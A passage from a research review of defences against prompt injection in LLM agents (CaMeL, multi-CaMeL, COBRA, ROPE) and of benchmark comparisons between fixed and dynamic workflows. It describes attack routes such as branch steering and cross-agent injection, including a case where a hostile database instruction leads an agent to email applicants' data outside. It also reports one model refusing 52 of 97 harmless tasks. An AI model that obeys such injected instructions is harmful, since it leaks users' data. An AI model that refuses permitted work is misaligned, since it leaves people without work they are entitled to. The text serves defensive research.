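Labels on arguments also don't cover the choice of branch. Suppose every approved claim pays a fixed 20 dollars to the card on file. Both arguments are trusted, but the customer's message still determines whether the payment happens. In CaMeL's stricter mode, values computed under an untrusted condition inherit the condition's label. A rule that requires trusted data then blocks the payment, even though its arguments are constants. The rule also blocks honest claims, because any refund for damage depends on what the customer reports. The company would need either an exception for small fixed payments or a person to confirm the damage.

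Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a gap in this tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "pay" and changes it to "hold" only if the quarantined model finds the claim suspicious. When the model finds nothing suspicious, the program skips the assignment and the interpreter doesn't update the variable's label, so "pay" still counts as trusted even though it depended on the message. They also found that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the tracking. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of secret data, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

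Garby and colleagues built a small language for agents that closes such gaps, and proved its main property in Lean, a proof checker. The property, *noninterference*, is stronger than control-flow integrity. Changing the untrusted input cannot change the results that the labels protect, except by affecting whether the program finishes, so noninterference also prevents an attacker from choosing which branch the program takes. Programs can make exceptions but must mark them explicitly. On a set of banking tasks, the team's agent completed about as many as CaMeL did with its rules off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Turning on CaMeL's rules halved the number of tasks it completed, so readers need to know whether the rules were on to interpret reports of its performance.

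The first widely cited results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the original 2025 figures. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

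Narisetty and colleagues warn against relying on such figures, because the benchmark's designers fixed the attacks before the defence existed. Attacks tailored to twelve earlier defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests. Those defences relied on a model to recognise or ignore hostile text, whereas CaMeL's control-flow guarantee does not. Better wording alone therefore can't defeat the guarantee, but it can still influence the branches and arguments that the guarantee doesn't cover.

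### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but in a system with several agents, the "user" is often another agent. Suppose a refund agent reads a customer's message and sends a payment agent the request "process this claim", along with a summary of the message. The payment agent's planning model treats the whole text as a trusted request. If the summary includes an instruction from the customer's message, that instruction can become a step in the payment agent's program.

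Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents, each protected by CaMeL without extra rules. A coordinating agent had one agent fetch job applicants' details from a database and another send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a hostile instruction. The coordinator and the database agent followed the same plans as in a harmless run, but the agent that sent the summary also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The planning model that added this step had received the hostile instruction as part of its request.

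They also prove that in any hierarchy with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users can ask an agent to return a tool's result or pass it on to another tool or agent, which is what such systems are for.

Their extension, *multi-CaMeL*, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, and the interpreter rejects the call if this text depends on any tool output. The other carries data, with its labels attached, to the receiving agent's program but not to its planning model. In the refund example, the payment agent would receive the fixed instruction "pay the listed claims" and, separately, the list. Every planning model then receives only trusted text, so a reviewer can in principle replace each call to an agent with that agent's plan and obtain one plan for the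 whole system.

To measure the effect, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under a coordinator, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
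| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two comes from about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, which alone would be weak evidence for multi-CaMeL. But all of those attacks crossed from one agent's data into another's instructions, which is the route that multi-CaMeL blocks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so for that model the benchmark shows CaMeL's drawbacks but no benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5.

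Protection reduces task completion much more for some models than for others. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 completed about a quarter fewer tasks than without protection, while GPT-4.1 completed about two thirds fewer. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack, and this partly explains its low scores. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% with protection.

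On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the extra loss from multi-CaMeL as modest, which fits this result but not the one on the divided AgentDojo tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 15.5 points more with multi-CaMeL than with ordinary CaMeL.

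Most failures on harmless tasks happened because a plan lacked an action that proved necessary only after a tool had returned its result. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The calling program, written before the answer arrived, used that data without checking the dates.

The tests used no rules on arguments, so the zero attack rate doesn't rule out data influencing amounts or branches. The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent has a single caller. Extending it to systems in which agents call one another in a cycle, or communicate through shared memory, remains an open problem.

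### Attacks that stay on declared branches

More branches let a plan handle more situations, but they also give an attacker more paths to choose from. This matters most for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write the whole program, including what to do if a cookie banner appears or a page fails to load, without seeing the screen. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that a given run never used.

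Foerster and colleagues introduced the term *branch steering* for attacks that use misleading content to send a run down whichever of the plan's branches the attacker prefers. In tests reported in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), fixing a branching plan in advance gave almost no protection. On the 74 attacks that ordinary agents could also face, the attacker succeeded 89.5% of the time against an agent with such a plan and 94.4% of the time against one that chose each action as it went.

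Their defence, COBRA, limits which sites and tools each branch may use and which values it may send. It sets these limits before the run reads untrusted content. Programs outside the models then check every outgoing web request and tool call. A branch's permissions expire when the run leaves it. None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, and it kept 97% of the fixed-plan agent's performance on harmless tasks. Turning off the relevant protection raised attack success to between 55% and 100%, depending on the type of attack.

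Zingrillo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the harmful action violates the limits in force at that point, so the zero does not rule out harm within those limits. If the small-refund branch of the refund workflow allows payments under 50 dollars to the card on file, for example, a customer could obtain 49 dollars for an undamaged lamp without it counting as a successful attack. A reviewer should therefore assume that an attacker can choose any branch, and should judge whether the worst outcome each branch's limits allow is acceptable.

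Limiting the argument values in a call doesn't limit how many times an agent can make it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires the decision to make a call to be authorized separately from the arguments, and this also applies to retrying the call or making it in a batch. Each authorization applies to one specific action, and the system uses it up before the tool runs. If a company issued only ten authorizations for payments on an order, an eleventh payment would fail whatever the message contained. In a test with 400 coding tasks, no unauthorized action got through, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks.

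### Tasks that depend on what the data says

The main objection to fixed plans is that some requests don't contain enough information to plan from. For example, an employee might ask an agent to carry out the tasks listed in a colleague's email. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence that can update its plan, identifies six such tasks in AgentDojo, and CaMeL completed none of them. Xiang and colleagues give another example: fixing a program whose tests fail, where each repair depends on the latest error message. They argue that AgentDojo makes fixed plans look better than they are, because only six of its 97 tasks require a change of plan.

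*AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark built to require planning during the run. *AutoDojo* (2026) repeats *AgentDyn*'s finding that, with every model, CaMeL completed no tasks and no attacks succeeded. But *AutoDojo* classes 18 of the benchmark's 60 tasks as fully specified by the request, and notes that CaMeL would need extensive rules written for these tasks. CaMeL's failure to complete any tasks may therefore partly reflect missing rules, and it can't show what share of the tasks is impossible to plan in advance.

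Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that many assistants don't need to change their plans. An email and calendar assistant should rarely base its actions on what a stranger wrote. Its plan only has to be flexible enough to include steps such as messaging each regular collaborator, even if nobody knows who they are when the plan is written. They concede that planning ahead may be difficult for an assistant that manages files, when one command depends on the result of another.

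For computer use, Foerster and colleagues answer the objection by putting branches in the plan. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks. This shows that a model can plan many such tasks without seeing the screen, though with a large loss in performance. Xiang and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every possible error in advance, and point out that every added condition gives an attacker another choice to influence.

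ControlValve, a defence by Jha and colleagues (2025), fixes the permitted paths but lets the agent choose among them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes its two stages. Before the run, a model draws a graph of the allowed calls and writes plain-language rules for each arrow. During the run, a program checks that each action follows an arrow, and another model judges whether the action obeys that arrow's rules.

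A reviewer can apply the gate-coverage check to such a graph, and the program's check is as strict as the graph. The rules protect less well because a model interprets them. If the graph or the rules allow too much, that weakness lasts for the whole task.

Another approach leaves the order of steps open and controls where sensitive values come from. In *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a model reads only the trusted request and decides which sources may supply each sensitive argument. The sources can be the request itself, an authenticated sender whom the user named, or protected records such as completed orders. Before each call that changes something, a program checks that every restricted value appears in a source permitted for it. If the employee asks the agent to follow Alice's email, the check accepts values from Alice's verified account but not from someone who merely signs as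 Alice.

On *AgentDyn* with GPT-4o-mini, an undefended agent completed 46.7% of tasks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With DRIFT, it completed 18.3% of tasks. These results are good evidence that an agent can resist these attacks without a fixed order of steps. But ROPE's rules restrict values and contain no counter, so a refund workflow would still need a limit on the number of payments.

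Some restrictions on sources would make a task impossible. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of finding the code repository that provides a certain function. The agent can check the repository's identifier only against the hosting site, so it has to trust something on that site.

Xiang and colleagues propose letting the agent change its plan during the run, with a model judging each change. To make the judge harder to manipulate, they would show it only a structured description of the proposed change, not the text that prompted it. If a customer asks for store credit, for example, the judge would see the new store-credit step and its place in the workflow, but not the customer's message. Xiang and colleagues accept that this gives up a formal guarantee, since the judge can be wrong.

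## What benchmark comparisons show about fixed and run-specific workflows

A company that runs only reviewed, fixed graphs loses any benefit a run could get from choosing its own structure. The tasks CaMeL fails to complete are one measure of that loss, but they also reflect its security restrictions. Studies of workflow design measure the loss in settings without an attacker by comparing fixed workflows with ones that vary from run to run.

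### A fixed workflow against an agent loop

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared agent loops with fixed workflows on 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine and planning. Each fixed workflow was a Python function that a researcher had written and tuned on practice data. The loop had the same tools and model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The fixed workflows scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 and cost $0.70 per 100 examples, while the loop averaged 0.56 and cost $1.66. The fixed workflows scored higher on 12 of the 19 tasks and cost less on all of them.

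The loop was at a disadvantage because its default prompt included nothing the researchers had learned about the order of the steps. The result therefore reflects the value of that knowledge as well as of a fixed order. When the researchers tuned a single prompt for each task, partly by describing a procedure to follow, one model call without tools matched the loop's average.

The benchmark closest to the refund workflow is the retail part of τ-bench, which simulates conversations with a shop's customers. The loop scored 0.56 on it and the fixed workflow 0.52, but the loop cost 48% more. The fixed workflow contained a branch, since a model chose between several prepared variants, but a reviewer could have read all of them beforehand.

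### Choosing from a prepared bank

*FlowBank* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) prepares several workflows and picks one for each question. In each of 30 search rounds, a model edits the code of an earlier workflow, and the system tests the new version on training questions. After seven rounds, the search starts to favour workflows that answer questions the others miss. A question that no workflow solves gets a weight of 1, and one that three workflows solve gets a weight of 1/4. The system then scales the weights to add up to 1.

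The system then keeps the smallest group of workflows with at least 96% of the full collection's coverage. A small neural network is trained to predict each workflow's accuracy and cost on a given question, and the system sends each new question to the workflow with the best predicted trade-off.

Yuan and colleagues compared FlowBank with two other systems. AFlow runs a similar search but deploys only the single best workflow. ScoreFlow trains a model to write a new workflow for every question. GPT-4o mini executed the workflows in all cases. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of mathematics, programming, reading and exam questions:

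| System | Model that designs the workflows | Average score | Relative cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow (fixed) | Qwen3-8B | 68.56 | 100 |
| AFlow (fixed) | GPT-4o | 70.40 | 109 |
| ScoreFlow (generated) | Qwen3-8B | 69.51 | 132 |
| FlowBank (selected) | Qwen3-8B | 73.40 | 92 |

FlowBank beat the better fixed workflow by 3.0 points and cost 15% less. A test on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. FlowBank scored 61.07 with one workflow in the bank and 67.94 with five. Better selection could add much more. On MATH, another set of competition problems, FlowBank scored 69.34, but it would have scored 83.74 if it had always chosen the right workflow from the same bank.

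A reviewer can read five workflows, but the candidates for the bank included ScoreFlow's generator. If the generator is in the final bank, it can write a new workflow that nobody has reviewed. A company could exclude it, though that might reduce accuracy.

### Writing a workflow for each question

The results for generation in the same table are mixed. ScoreFlow scored 0.95 points higher than AFlow when both used the same designer model, but 0.89 points lower when AFlow used GPT-4o as its designer.

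Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, compared the two systems with a different executor, Qwen-Plus. They also ran AFlow's fixed workflow five times on four of the benchmarks and counted the questions it answered correctly at least once:

| Benchmark | Fixed (AFlow) | Generated (ScoreFlow) | Fixed, correct at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 90.30% | 91.48% | 92.45% |
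| HotpotQA (reading) | 77.57% | 76.85% | not tested |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 96.58% | 97.79% | 96.87% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 82.92% | 84.35% | 83.39% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 99.24% | 98.91% | 99.24% |
| MBPP (programming) | 89.74% | 89.63% | not tested |

Generation scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on three, with an average advantage of 0.44 points. The researchers argue that much of its benefit comes from random variation between runs, since repeating a fixed workflow covers about as many questions. The last column is weak evidence for this, because someone with five different answers usually doesn't know which is right. Comparing the first two columns gives better evidence that generation adds little on these tasks.

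The study's token counts exclude running the workflows on test questions, so they don't show how many tokens each answer takes. Finding a good fixed workflow takes many tokens, and AFlow's search used about 31 million for MATH alone. The study's own search has a model predict each candidate's score and checks the prediction on 1% to 3% of the validation questions. It used 54% to 83% fewer tokens and lost an average of 0.61 points.

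### Changing the workflow during the run

*AgentConductor* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises its workflow after a failure. A small trained model estimates the difficulty of a programming problem and writes a graph of agents, such as a planner, a coder and a tester, which all run on GPT-4o mini. If the resulting code fails its tests, the small model uses the errors to write another graph. The system stops after the second graph, whether or not the code works.

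MetaGPT, which organises agents like a software team, was the strongest fixed baseline on average. AgentConductor solved 58.8% of the problems in APPS, compared with MetaGPT's 51.3%. AgentConductor also led by 3.5 and 3.2 points on two other sets of contest problems. The paper gives the lead on APPS as 14.6 percentage points, but the difference is 7.5 points, which is a relative improvement of 14.6%.

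On APPS, AgentConductor used half as many tokens as AFlow, but the paper gives no token count for MetaGPT. The ablations don't include a second attempt with the same graph, so some of the gain may come from seeing the failed tests. A fixed workflow with a loop limited to two rounds could use that information too.

*DyFlow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replans more often. A designer model writes a small graph for the next subgoal, using 11 kinds of step, such as generating an answer or reviewing a solution. Another model executes the graph, then the designer reads a summary of the results and either plans another stage or stops. With Phi-4 as the executor, DyFlow averaged 61.45 on five benchmarks, compared with 57.50 for AFlow's fixed workflow.

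When the designer had to plan everything in one stage, the average fell to 56.48. This suggests that replanning adds about five points, but the designer had been trained to plan in stages, so the one-stage version was at a disadvantage.

On the 250 test problems from MATH, DyFlow solved 191 for $0.30 and AFlow solved 185 for $0.21. Each correct answer cost about 0.16 cents with DyFlow and 0.11 cents with AFlow. A difference of six problems could easily be due to chance, so the average over five benchmarks is better evidence of a gain.

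The DyFlow paper also proves that dynamic planning is never worse than a fixed workflow. A planner that can react to results can also ignore them and use the same graph every time, so the best reactive planner must do at least as well as the best fixed graph. The proof applies only to the best possible planner, which training may not produce. The agent loop in Kumar and colleagues' study could have called its tools in the same order as the fixed workflow, yet it did worse on most tasks.

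### Same model, different budgets

None of these comparisons gave both sides the same number of tokens. The AgentConductor researchers limited competing workflow optimizers to 20 agents, the most their own system should need in two turns, but one agent may use far more tokens than another. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) reports the same difficulty with seven single- and multi-agent configurations on ten benchmarks. The configurations had the same step limits but used different numbers of tokens, and whether a configuration helped depended on the task.

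Using separate agents may also contribute little to a multi-agent workflow's gain. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that if all the agents use the same model, one agent can play their roles in turn within a single conversation. Under certain conditions, the single agent produces the same transcripts with the same probabilities, often at a lower cost. For example, three agents that each read a 10,000-token document process 30,000 tokens in total, whereas a single agent can process the document once and reuse the stored result. A reviewer may still prefer separate nodes, because combining approval and payment in one conversation removes the approval gate from the graph.

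### How the survey's advice fits the results

Yue and colleagues advise giving a run only as much freedom as the task requires. They consider a fixed workflow often sufficient when the possible steps are limited, a reliable test can compare candidate workflows, and the tasks are repetitive. They recommend selection for tasks that differ mainly in difficulty, generation for tasks that need different structures, and editing when the run reveals information that nobody could have planned for. They present these as patterns in the literature, not as laws.

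The small difference between AFlow and ScoreFlow supports starting with a fixed workflow. FlowBank scored 3.9 points more than ScoreFlow at 30% lower cost, which supports trying to select an existing workflow before generating a new one, though FlowBank's bank may have included the generator.

AgentConductor's results fit the advice less well. Yue and colleagues name programming with automatic tests as a typical case for a fixed workflow, yet AgentConductor beat MetaGPT by 3.2 to 7.5 points on contest problems. It led by only 1.7 and 2.8 points on two sets of basic programming tasks. Repetitive tasks with a reliable test may therefore still benefit from editing the workflow if they are hard enough.

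DyFlow also helped on mathematics and medical questions, where all the information is available at the start. In these cases, the run reveals the model's own mistakes. A fixed review step was not enough to improve the average score in the same study. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer, averaged 53.36, compared with 53.44 for a plain prompt.

Using tools doesn't necessarily require a flexible workflow either. On MedAgentBench, where an agent works with simulated medical records, Kumar and colleagues' fixed workflow scored 0.87 and the loop scored 0.69, at almost the same cost.

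### What the averages leave out

Anyone approving a system needs to know how much its graphs vary, and Yue and colleagues recommend reporting this. They point to RobustFlow, a workflow generator trained to favour structures that stay the same when a user rewords a request. Its developers measured how similar workflows were, comparing both their steps and their whole graphs. For a refund system, such measurements would help show whether an approval step disappears when a customer phrases a complaint differently.

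The AgentConductor study reports that the system used sparser graphs for easier problems. Training penalised graphs with more than 4, 7 or 10 nodes, depending on the problem's difficulty. On APPS and HumanEval, all the trained system's graphs had a valid format and stayed within these limits. This is evidence that training can limit graph size, but a learned limit is weaker than one the engine enforces.

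The studies also report average costs rather than the cost of the most expensive run. The loop in Kumar and colleagues' study cost an average of 1.66 cents per example. That average could come from 100 runs at 1.66 cents each, or from 99 runs at 1 cent and one at 67 cents, about 40 times the average, so a reviewer can't tell from it how much a single run might cost. The researchers do mention that some poorly planned experiments with loops cost hundreds of dollars. On a task about basketball rules, a loop with automatically learned tools cost $68.40 per 100 examples and scored 0.72, while an automatically learned fixed workflow that started from those tools cost $1.44 and scored 0.74.

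None of the studies tested whether a person could review the workflows, and a fixed workflow isn't always easy to read. For three tasks, Kumar and colleagues' learning methods produced Python programs, some with hundreds of steps, that bypassed the intended tools and called no model. Most worked well on new examples, but the researchers leave auditing learned workflows to future work. AgentConductor writes much shorter graphs in a readable format, but it writes at least one for every problem, and a second only after the first has failed.

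The results may also not apply to the models of late 2026, which are far stronger than GPT-4o mini, Phi-4 or DeepSeek-V3.1. In the DyFlow study, the gain on MATH over asking the model to reason step by step was 5.3 points with Phi-4 and 3.6 with the stronger GPT-4.1 mini. The gain also shrank on three other benchmarks, but it grew from 11.1 to 21.8 points on SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning. Better models may therefore need less replanning on some tasks and make better use of it on others. HumanEval leaves little room to measure a difference, because a fixed workflow already solves 99% of it.
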